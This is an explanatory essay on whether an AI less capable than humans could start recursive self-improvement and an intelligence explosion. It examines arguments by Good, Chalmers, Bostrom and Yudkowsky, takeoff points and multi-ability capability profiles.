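# Could an AI less intelligent than humans design one more intelligent than humans?

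## The intelligence explosion argument and the place of human level in it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond human intelligence, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The idea goes back to the 1950s. Many writers now call it the singularity, although that word also has looser uses. Writers usually begin their accounts of the process at human level, where a machine matches a typical skilled human across nearly all cognitive tasks, and expect machines well beyond any human to follow fairly soon after.

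It is less clear why the process could begin only once AI reaches human level. Designing AI is one skill among many, and a machine might be quite good at it while failing at much of what people do easily. Whether that would be enough depends on what the argument requires of the machine that starts the process.

### Improvement with and without a loop

A successor is an AI system produced wholly or largely by an earlier AI system. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI system produces a successor that is better at producing successors. The word "self" is a little misleading, since the improvement can happen across a series of systems, none of which changes after it is built.

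Many kinds of improvement involve no such loop. A chess program that plays against itself all night and adjusts its own settings will play better chess by morning, but it will be no better at adjusting settings, and its gains will stop when the adjusting procedure can improve it no further. If engineers instead ask a program that writes programs for a better program-writer, and it delivers one, they can give the same task to the result. In this case, the skill being improved is also the skill used to make the improvement. In *The Singularity*, which examines the whole argument, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) offers programming ability as a plausible example of a capacity that amplifies itself in this way.

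I. J. Good had drawn nearly the same distinction in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). By his definition, an organisation learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is also a procedure, which he labelled type II, and type II learning means getting better at modifying. The difficulty Good saw is that the machine has to recognise when it has improved. He could cite a formula for how well points have been separated into clusters, but he thought such a criterion hard to find for more general tasks. Any AI design loop needs a similar criterion in the form of an evaluator, which is a human or automatic test of whether a candidate design is better than the current one.

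### Good's argument

A few years after the lecture, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the version of the argument that later writers quote. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Humans would need to invent only the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but he declined to guess what principles they would use.

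An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself, and a machine could be a better designer than humans without being able to do that. The argument passes over this step quickly, but Chalmers fills the gap by pointing out that humans built the machine, so it is one of the things humans can design. If the machine can design something better than anything humans can design, it can therefore design something better than itself.

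Human ability matters in the argument because humans are the first designers. If the reasoning holds, a machine that designs better than its makers can design a machine better than itself. The reasoning doesn't establish whether a machine that designs less well than its makers could produce something even slightly better than itself.

Good's definition is also much stronger than his argument requires. An ultraintelligent machine must surpass humans at diplomacy, medicine and poetry, but the argument depends only on its ability to design machines. Good presented ultraintelligence as sufficient for an explosion and did not claim that it was the weakest sufficient condition.

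Good's IBM lecture had set a looser condition. He thought that once there was a "good enough" machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He did not compare the machine with humans there. But he guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it neared a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He gave no figure for that size. He had the human brain in mind as a comparison and estimated that its cortex has about five billion neurons, but he also remarked that the chimpanzee has almost as many.

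History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 paper with the concept, but Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, finds the mechanism already in the 1959 text. The timeline also lists an earlier remark by Alan Turing, from 1951, that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The difference between the 1959 and 1965 texts matters somewhat for the place of human level, because the first ties the start of the process to what the machine can do as a designer, while the second ties it to a comparison with people.

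### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a slightly lower bar than human level as defined above. "AI+" is a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He assumes at first that a single measure of intelligence applies to all systems, but later reworks the argument so that it requires only a capacity that amplifies itself.

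Chalmers's equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI before long, by which he means within centuries. The premise does not involve machines designing other machines. He supports it by observing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

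According to the extension premise, AI will lead to AI+ within decades. Because this step starts at human level and ends above the best human, the premise is the one closest to the popular picture of a threshold. If programmers reach AI by writing a program or running a learning algorithm, they can probably improve that program or algorithm, as they have with nearly every earlier one. Chalmers calls methods that can be improved in this way extendible. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as he notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Nor is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. The premise does not require the AI to do any of the designing, because human engineers could carry out the whole step.

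Only the amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, contains the loop in which each system creates a more intelligent one. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its human or artificial creator, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that if one system is more intelligent than another by δ, it can create something at least δ more intelligent than anything the other can create. Since AI₀ created AI₁, AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ can create an AI₃, and so on. This holds only if there are no defeaters, his term for things such as a war or a decision to stop that would keep systems from using their capacities.

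The induction depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases more than a hundredfold over 49 generations. But Chalmers also considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In that case, every system still designs a more intelligent successor, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, so there is no intelligence explosion.

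Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail because intelligence may not track design capacity very well, so a more intelligent system need not be a better designer. He raises this as a weakness in the argument for an explosion, but if design ability can lag behind general intelligence, there is no obvious reason why it could not also run ahead of it.

Human level thus enters the three premises in different ways, and it is hardly needed in the amplification premise. The induction uses the relation between a machine and whatever created it. The phrase "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" appears because the sequence starts with humans.

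The argument doesn't depend on absolute levels of intelligence, so one might worry that it proves too much. The philosopher Prinz (2013) complained that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, it would follow by induction that the singularity already exists. Chalmers's own version has some protection, because the induction starts from an AI+ and none had been built. A version that lets weaker machines start the process lacks that protection. Computers have helped people design computers for decades without causing an explosion, so anyone who drops human level as the entry condition needs to say what replaces it. A natural candidate is the takeoff point, the lowest level of AI design ability at which a system can produce a successor better at AI design than itself.

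### Human-level AI as the starting line

*When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000), an essay that the journal *Futures* later published, states the disputed view: "Human-level artificial intelligence leads quickly to greater-than-human-level artificial intelligence." The philosopher Nick Bostrom was very confident in this prediction and expected humans and machines to be roughly matched only briefly.

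Bostrom's main reason is faster hardware, not the feedback loop a reader of Good would expect. If computing speed keeps doubling every two years, the same software will run 128 times as fast fourteen years after the first human-level machine, and the software will probably improve too. The essay discusses the feedback loop separately, in which machines design smarter machines that design their successors in less time, and Bostrom is much less sure about it. Returns to AI research may diminish once the easy discoveries have been made, and he sees no clear way to predict whether they will. His confident "quickly" therefore rests on ordinary progress continuing past human level, which doesn't require machines to design anything.

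Chalmers does not count a faster machine as a more intelligent one, but he shows how strongly speed and intelligence could combine. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first round takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months, so infinitely many generations would fit within four years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, but many generations could still fit into a short time.

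Other authors define an intelligence explosion as starting from human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, still use parity between AI and human cognition as a reference point, and ask how much AI research effort will grow after it. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, instead defines it as a rapid increase to superintelligence as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones, which uses human level only to measure how high the process goes.

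Bostrom's later descriptions also leave some room for an AI below human level to start the process. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), it begins with a "seed AI", a machine intelligence "sufficiently advanced" and easy enough to modify that it can make a smarter version of itself. He did not specify how advanced it must be, although he introduced the idea as one way of getting from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the sixth chapter of his 2014 book, he allowed there that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, and that one with strong AI research skills might use them to build the skills it lacked.

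### Starting below human level

In one paragraph at the end of his case for the premises, Chalmers writes that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level". A system with an overall intelligence far below that of humans might still be able to improve itself or design further systems, producing a significantly more intelligent system. If that system could do the same in turn, the process would lead through AI and AI+ to AI++ without anyone having to build a human-level machine directly.

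Chalmers then qualifies this. The clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way is humanity, if it can build AI+, and he finds it "not obvious" that less intelligent systems can do the same. His footnote offers two candidates. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement, is an example in theory, but no one had implemented it and Chalmers saw large practical obstacles. Evolution might count indirectly, since less intelligent creatures did give rise to more intelligent ones, but this happened through reproduction and selection, and he has a more direct kind of creation in mind. He presents the existence of such systems only as a hypothesis that "should at least be noted".

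It is unclear whether a subhuman AI, one that falls well short of human level on a substantial share of cognitive tasks, could reach the takeoff point. The computer scientist Toby Walsh has criticised the intelligence explosion argument for treating human intelligence as a tipping point. But even if human level is not special in general, it could still be a tipping point for AI design if that work draws on nearly everything humans can do.

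Whether the loop can start below human level affects how much time people have to prepare. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of the transition, sorts the possibilities by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence: decades or centuries, months or years, or minutes to days. The length of the transition determines which responses are feasible. Good was already concerned with it in 1959, and welcomed work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would give people more time to adapt. If the loop can start below human level, part of the process will have happened before AI reaches that level, and anyone who waits for a machine that people agree to call human-level will begin preparing late. If only systems at human level or above can start the loop, a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is also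 a forecast of the earliest date at which an explosion could begin.

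## What "subhuman", "superhuman" and "design" mean

The word "subhuman" suggests a single scale of intelligence, with the AI below humans. If such a scale exists, and the ability to design AI rises along it with every other ability, then a subhuman AI is also worse than humans at designing AI. But if abilities vary separately, an AI could be worse than humans at other things and still be at least as good at designing AI.

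### One scale or many abilities

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) uses the name "linear model" for the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this assumption, because a curve of intelligence over time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. For example, a chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* puts the language model GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the chart's vertical axis her least favourite of all time. An AI that designs AI well but handles everyday matters like a small child has no place on the chart, so anyone who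 accepts the axis rules out such an AI before looking at any evidence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think human level is a poor marker. People have moved it when machines reached a milestone such as mastery of chess, and they could just as well have chosen apes as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at human tasks such as spelling. More fundamentally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and they think any reduction of it to one quantity is arbitrary. To get a single score, one has to divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number.

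The alternative is a capability profile, which rates a system separately on many abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes one with ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the profile would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms.

Some evidence supports the linear model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each AI model a single capability number and finds that it predicts test scores well, although which of two models does better can depend on the domain. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) likewise finds that AI systems have profiles of similar shape and differ mainly in level. So one scale may put current AI systems in a sensible order. But these findings don't show that people fit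 on that scale, or that systems designed by AI would have profiles of the same shape.

If intelligence is a profile of skills, human level is a demanding standard, because an AI with a few serious gaps falls short of it. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) points out that the first machine to be at least as good as a human at every skill will be much better at many of them, so it may seem "very super-human". It also considers a looser sense, in which a machine's strengths make up for its weaknesses, but finds this hard to define. Price alone would not work as the measure, because companies already pay more for some microscopes than for an employee. The page also warns that predictions about human-level AI may apply before any AI technically qualifies.

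Subhuman AI therefore includes both a chess program and a machine that outdoes every scientist but can't follow a film or run a meeting. We can infer very little about how well a system designs AI from the fact that it is subhuman.

The meaning of "superhuman" varies just as much. AI Impacts (2022) applies it to a set of AI systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. The first human-level AI would probably already meet this definition. A stricter definition requires a system to exceed the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The claim that subhuman AI could lead to superhuman AI is much stronger under the stricter definition.

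### An invented example

Suppose someone scores two AI systems and a human researcher from 0 to 100 on five abilities. The last three rows combine these made-up scores using different weights.

| | System A | System B | Human researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Choosing experiments and judging results | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Recalling published work | 80 | 70 | 40 |
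| Understanding everyday scenes | 20 | 70 | 80 |
| Dealing with people | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| **Total with equal weights** | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| **Total for design, if code counts 40%, judgement 40%, recall 20%** | 72 | 46 | 60 |
| **Total for design, if code counts 20%, judgement 70%, recall 10%** | 61 | 38 | 65 |

With equal weights, both systems fall below the human and System A comes last. If only the three research abilities count and judgement matters no more than code, System A comes first. If AI design depends mostly on judgement, the human is ahead again. Two people could therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about whether System A is a subhuman designer, because they have different views of how AI research works, particularly which ability limits its progress.

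These totals also assume that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, penalises weak scores more heavily. Over all five abilities, it lowers System A from 52 to 43 but the human only from 64 to 62. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies a geometric mean to real scores from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025). GPT-5 got 58 per cent with an ordinary average and 16 per cent with a geometric mean, largely because it had scored zero on storing long-term memories. (Fourati replaced the zero with a tiny number, since otherwise the geometric mean would be zero.) For an AI designer, the right formula depends on whether something else, such as written notes, can substitute for the missing ability.

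### Three kinds of subhuman designer

A "subhuman designer" could be any of the following:

- (a) A specialist is worse than humans at most tasks but as good as they are at AI design, or better.
- (b) A crowd consists of copies that each design AI less well than a good researcher, but that make up the difference because they are faster, cheaper and more numerous.
- (c) An outmatched designer is worse than human researchers at AI design even with its speed, cost and numbers counted.

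System A is a specialist if code and judgement matter equally. If judgement matters most, it is a crowd or an outmatched designer, depending on how much its speed and numbers can achieve. A system that trailed good researchers by the same margin at everything could never be a specialist. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures unevenness by how much a system's lead or lag relative to people varies between tasks. By that measure, such a system would be perfectly smooth.

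In the mildest version of the thesis, an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine reaches human level. This requires only a specialist. Good's argument applies almost unchanged to a specialist that designs better than its makers, though one that only equals them needs some further advantage, such as speed. This version is the easiest to accept because its only new assumption is that such a lopsided system can exist. Morris and colleagues take the possibility seriously and suggest watching for spikes in coding and other AI research skills as a sign of recursive self-improvement. They also think a system probably needs some minimum of memory or planning before its strengths can have much impact.

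In a bolder version, no single AI has to match a good researcher, but there must be many AIs, and quantity must be able to replace quality in AI research. Cost then becomes part of the definition. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce human work at any cost from AI that can do so at human cost, and considers human cost the relevant standard for AI development ramping up into an intelligence explosion. A machine that matches a top researcher but costs ten billion dollars a year would hardly speed up research, whereas a less capable one that costs a dollar a day might.

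The boldest version puts the takeoff point below human design ability by every measure, so it requires an outmatched designer, a machine that is worse at design than its makers. This is what "nothing special happens at human level" means if it is a claim about design ability itself. Good's reasoning doesn't support this version, because the machine's makers are better designers than the machine. They are also likely to be looking for the same improvements and to find them sooner. The version therefore needs a separate argument, but it is still coherent. The takeoff point is defined by comparing a system with its own successor, not with people, and makers usually stop before they have found every improvement.

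The newsletter Planned Obsolescence says AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make some progress there without any humans, however slowly, even though removing the humans would still be a catastrophic loss. Machines have never reached adequacy in farming, because tractors produce nothing without people. A system that was barely adequate at AI research would be a worse designer than humans, but it could still keep improving AI without them. AI reaches "parity" later, when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people would. Humans would probably still be better at many subtasks then.

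### Which humans

Burnell and colleagues would compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That is reasonable for memory or reasoning but useless for AI design, because the median adult can't design an AI system at all, and any program that tunes a neural network would count as superhuman. Morris and colleagues allow for a sample of experts instead. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes scales that cover the whole human distribution, from questions nearly everyone can answer to those only a tiny fraction can. Such a scale can measure a rare skill, though it still measures people one at a time.

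Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, but modern AI systems are built by research communities, using their computers, software, published papers and records of what failed. The step from "designs better than its makers" to "can design something better than itself" therefore holds only if the machine outperforms the whole community, which it might not do even if it outperformed every researcher individually.

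The gap between one person's abilities and humanity's is large in other fields too. AI Impacts observes that no single person is human-level by its definition, because only the population as a whole can do every job as well as the people who specialise in it. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, thought that a single agent with every ability AI had in 2020 would outperform any person on average across all possible problems, but perhaps not humanity as one agent.

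The machine has some of the community's advantages too, since it can read the papers and run the software. People can also use the machine, and once they do, it has to outperform the community working with the machine's help, which is a higher standard than outperforming the community that built it. Planned Obsolescence uses "supremacy" for the point where AI meets this standard and work would go faster without the humans. AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a chess computer. An intelligence explosion doesn't require supremacy, because human contributions don't prevent machines from improving one another.

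### What counts as designing

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses "AI research and development" to mean any scientific or engineering work that makes AI more capable, such as collecting data, inventing training procedures, designing chips and building tools for AI to use. It divides the work roughly between research scientists, who form hypotheses and decide which experiments deserve computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, watch the experiments and fix the bugs. An AI that did any part of this work could be said to design AI, so it matters how much of it the AI does.

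The least demanding form of design is improving one component. A program might find a faster way to do a calculation that training depends on, while people do everything else. The result is a better AI system but hardly a successor, because the program didn't produce most of it. The improvement also doesn't create a self-improvement loop unless it makes the program better at finding further improvements.

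An AI could also produce a whole successor with human help. It might write nearly all the code and run the experiments while people choose the direction, supply what it lacks and judge the results. Each successor could help build the next in the same way, but the ability to produce a better one would belong to the AI and the people together. The more the people contribute, the less the AI has to, and the easier the thesis is to satisfy, until it holds even for a tool with no design ability, such as a text editor.

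An AI that produces a successor alone has nobody to make up for its weaknesses, so the takeoff point is higher. Toner and colleagues note that AI research also depends on raising money, hiring people and buying or renting hardware. It seems fair to count an AI as working alone even if people provide the computers and electricity, as long as the ideas, the code and the judgement of results come from the AI.

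### One leap or a chain of steps

A subhuman AI might design a superhuman one directly, or it might design a slightly better subhuman AI, which then designs a better one, and so on. Suppose that design ability is a number, that human researchers are at 100 and that the first system is at 50. If each system designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the first system's own design reaches only 55, but the seventh successor reaches 97 and designs the eighth, which reaches 107. No system makes a large jump, and the one that designs the first superhuman AI is itself nearly at human level.

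Each designer in the chain has to do less than the designer in the leap, but every step has to succeed. If the gains halve each time, as in Chalmers's pessimistic case, the series levels off near 61. The first system would be above the takeoff point, but no system in the series would ever match human researchers. A low takeoff point is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion.

If intelligence is a single scale, any gradual chain from subhuman to superhuman has to pass through human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbers who take different paths to a summit but must all pass the three-quarter mark. They deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. If intelligence is instead a set of separate abilities, a system could surpass people at AI design first and overcome its other weaknesses much later, or all in one generation. No version of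 it would need to resemble a typical human. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose criticism of the linear model they build on, warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to come first might be caught off guard.

The notion of a takeoff point has a similar weakness, because it treats design ability as one quantity, although the example above shows that it has parts. A system that has brilliant ideas but writes poor code might start the loop at a lower total ability than one with the opposite profile, so there may be many takeoff points. The problem is less serious for design than for intelligence in general, because one can compare two designers by the systems they build, if the evaluator is sound, without deciding how much each of their abilities should count.

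### Hard cases

A chess program is superhuman at chess but still counts as a subhuman AI. It isn't a specialist in the sense above, because its strength is in chess rather than AI design. Chess also shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. People may be equally poor at designing AI, in which case a machine could be much better at it than any human and still be bad at it.

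A compiler, which translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, is a harder case because many compilers can compile themselves. Suppose programmers add a feature that makes compiled programs run faster. The old compiler translates the new source code, and the resulting compiler translates the same source code again. This second copy runs faster than the first, so a program has produced a better version of itself. But the improvement came from the programmers who wrote the feature, and the compiler applied it to itself only once. If the second copy repeats the job, it normally produces an exact duplicate, which engineers use as a check that the compiler works. A compiler's job is nearly the opposite of a designer's, because it has to preserve what a program does. Running the same procedure faster doesn't make it better at finding further improvements.

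How to classify a thousand copies of a mediocre programmer depends on whether one counts each copy or the whole group as the AI. Each copy is a subhuman designer, but the group might do better than a good researcher, in which case it would be a specialist if treated as a single system. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating whole systems, including their tools and any modules, but concede that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

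Whether the group does better depends on the task. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI succeeds at very long programming tasks mainly because they are easy to split up, so a giant team of people who each knew little about the project could do them too. The commenter expects less impressive results on work that is hard to delegate this way. Planned Obsolescence leaves open whether tens of thousands of agents writing "huge piles of horrendous slop code" might, over years, advance AI research a little.

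If each copy of a program has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding an improvement, a thousand copies will almost certainly find at least one, and on average they will find ten. But the group also needs an evaluator that can pick out those ten from about 990 failures. Without one, it is no more useful than a single copy. The attempts of identical copies are also unlikely to be independent, because if the improvement requires an idea that the program can't come up with, all thousand will miss it.

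## The argument that self-improvement could start below human level

Chalmers's paragraph on starting below human level compresses an argument that needs four premises:

1. Separability: an AI can be good at designing AI without being good at most other things.
2. Takeoff: some subhuman AI can produce a successor that is better at AI design than itself.
3. Persistence: the successors can do the same for enough generations, without the gains shrinking too quickly.
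4. Breadth: as design ability rises, it brings the other cognitive abilities with it.

If all four premises are true and nothing intervenes, a subhuman AI leads to a superhuman one. Only the takeoff premise is specific to a subhuman start. Every version of the intelligence explosion needs gains that persist, and most need better design to improve other abilities too, so doubts about persistence and breadth also count against an explosion that starts at human level. Separability matters mainly for the specialist. An outmatched designer could do without it, because a system equally weak at everything might still be able to improve on itself.

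### Capacities that amplify themselves

Chalmers gives a formal version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It uses parameters, which are functions that assign a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter G measures a capacity if one system has a higher G than another exactly when it has more of that capacity. Here, G can measure AI design ability, with human researchers at 1.

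G′ measures the capacity to create systems with G. G′(x) is the highest value of G among all the systems that x can create. If a designer with a G of 0.5 can build a system with a G of 0.55 but no higher, the designer's G′ is 0.55.

One parameter can track another strictly or loosely. Within some class of systems, G strictly tracks H if, whenever a has a higher G than b,

H(a) / H(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

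A system with twice the G then has at least twice the H. Loose tracking is a much weaker condition. It requires only that for any level of H, however high, there is a level of G above which every system in the class exceeds that level of H. A hundredfold rise in H might then require a thousandfold rise in G, but H can't stay below a fixed ceiling while G rises without limit.

A system is downstream from x if x created it, directly or through a chain of systems, each with a higher G than the last. G is self-amplifying relative to x if G′(x) is greater than G(x) and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x.

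Chalmers then needs only two premises: G is self-amplifying relative to us, and G loosely tracks H, some capacity that we care about, in the systems downstream from us. Call people AI₀. Because G′(AI₀) is greater than G(AI₀), people can create an AI₁ with a higher G than their own. Let δ be the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). Strict tracking gives

G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).

The second inequality holds because people created AI₁, so the best system they can create is at least as good as AI₁. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ that is better than itself by the factor δ, AI₂ can do the same, and G grows without limit unless a defeater prevents it. Because of loose tracking, H then reaches arbitrarily high levels too.

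The ratio G′/G is the factor by which a system can outdo itself. For G to be self-amplifying, this ratio must exceed 1 for the system that starts the chain, and it must not fall as G rises. The second condition is the proportionality thesis, with G in place of intelligence.

Ratios depend on the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to measures that fit intuitive judgements. The claim that a chain of machines will pass human researchers is safer in this respect, because rescaling doesn't change which of two designers is better. G also needs a separate test, such as a fixed set of design problems, because defining design ability only as the ability to build good designers would be circular.

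The argument also works with weaker assumptions. Tracking has to hold only within one type of system, so a single suitable architecture would be enough. Two capacities might amplify each other even if neither amplifies itself. And the process has to continue only for enough generations to produce systems far more intelligent than people.

### The takeoff point

The derivation does not depend on AI₀ being human, so a subhuman system s, with a G of 0.5, say, can take its place. The argument then requires G to be self-amplifying relative to s and to loosely track H downstream from s. If G′(s) is 0.55, each generation improves on the last by at least 10 per cent. The chain then passes human researchers by the eighth generation, as in the earlier example, and reaches a hundred times their level by the 56th, only seven generations later than a chain that starts with people.

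In these terms, the takeoff point is the lowest value of G at which some system has a G′ greater than its G. Taken literally, this definition is far too easy to satisfy, because a program could search every possible piece of source code up to some length and keep whatever it can prove to be an improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that such a search is certain to find a better program if there is one, but is not feasible in practice. The takeoff point should therefore be the lowest G at which a system can produce a better designer with an amount of time and computing power that somebody could actually supply, so it can fall as computers get cheaper. Chalmers leaves open whether a shortage of resources shows that a system lacks a capacity or merely keeps the system from using it.

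The proportionality thesis can't establish that the takeoff point is below human level. If the ratio G′/G never falls as G rises, a weaker system's ratio can't be higher than a stronger one's. Suppose people can build designers 10 per cent better than themselves. A system half as good as people might also manage a 10 per cent improvement, or it might be unable to build anything as good as itself. The thesis is consistent with both, so the takeoff premise needs other support.

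### Whether design ability comes apart from the rest

One objection to the intelligence explosion also gives some support to separability, because it suggests that a person can be better at designing intelligent systems than more intelligent people are. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability seems to have been enough for Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that many of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

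Human examples give this argument only limited support. Turing's contemporaries could all hold a conversation and find their way home, as could everyone who has designed a computer. A subhuman AI that specialized in designing AI would need a much wider gap between its design skill and its other abilities than any found among scientists.

On the other side, Yampolskiy classes self-improving software as "AI-complete", a label for the hardest problems in the field, because it requires a program that can write other programs. If writing programs takes every ability humans have, separability is false. But the label applies to the ability to write programs of every kind, and a designer needs only enough of that ability to make the next improvement. GPT-5 could write useful programs although it scored zero on storing long-term memories, so a good deal of programming ability can exist without at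 least one basic human faculty.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* says an "absolute prerequisite" for an explosion is that an artificial general intelligence become smart enough to understand its own design. The essay defines such an intelligence as having all the forms of intelligence that humans have, which rules out a subhuman start by definition. Understanding an AI's design may well be necessary for improving it deliberately, but it's hard to see why that would require social skill or a sense of direction. Muehlhauser and Salamon require less, since their feedback loop begins once programmers build an AI that is better than humans at AI design. A specialist could meet that condition while failing at many other tasks.

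### How capable the first designer has to be

Chalmers lists three structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level. The explosion may never start because people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves. Or returns may diminish from one generation to the next. He doubts that people are near an upper limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one.

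A limit of this kind can't keep a subhuman system from reaching human level, because people already show that human level is possible. But failure of takeoff is a bigger worry for a weaker designer. Chalmers thinks people are at a takeoff point because they can apparently emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them. That reason doesn't apply to a system that couldn't do either.

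He also considers whether improvement in small steps might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that any small change makes worse. He answers that designers can also spot a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it. A weak designer might be able to make only small changes, so this answer gives less support to the idea that self-improvement could start below human level.

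In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how little intelligence an AI would need to start improving itself. He considers Good's ultraintelligence far more than necessary.

Chalmers set evolution aside because it creates things too indirectly, but Yudkowsky uses it as a lower bound on the sophistication needed to design a human-level mind. He argues that, in principle, very little is needed, because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or the ability to do computer science research. It relied on brute force instead, going through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before humans appeared, on a naive estimate. The true number could be far higher if most planets with life never produce human-level intelligence.

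Yudkowsky then compares designers by how intelligently they search and how many possibilities they try. Natural selection was an unintelligent search that ran for an enormous time. Human engineers search intelligently but try few designs, and sixty years of their work on AI had not set off an intelligence explosion when he was writing. An AI could fall between the two, making improvements that are less clever than those of computer scientists but far more numerous. It could also use each improvement in its next search, which neither of the others could do. Natural selection, for example, produced *Homo erectus* but could not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to find the next mutation.

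This leaves room for a subhuman designer to succeed, but it doesn't show that one would. Yudkowsky acknowledges the opposite case, remarking that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. If AI design is like that, human computer scientists will have to keep improving the AI until it can do competitive computer science, because it will contribute very little before then. Self-improvement would then take off at roughly human design ability.

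Yudkowsky's upper bound on the ability needed for an intelligence explosion is an AI version of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science faster, and along more lines at once, than any designers before it. If such a system can't build something better than itself, he argues, people can't either. His median guess is that an explosion takes much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm, but significantly less than this fast parallel von Neumann. He bases the guess mostly on ignorance, reasoning that the range is wide and the answer probably isn't right at either end. Much of the range consists of systems that match or nearly match human researchers at design, so the guess is better support for the idea that a specialist in design could start an explosion than for the idea that an AI much worse than humans at design could.

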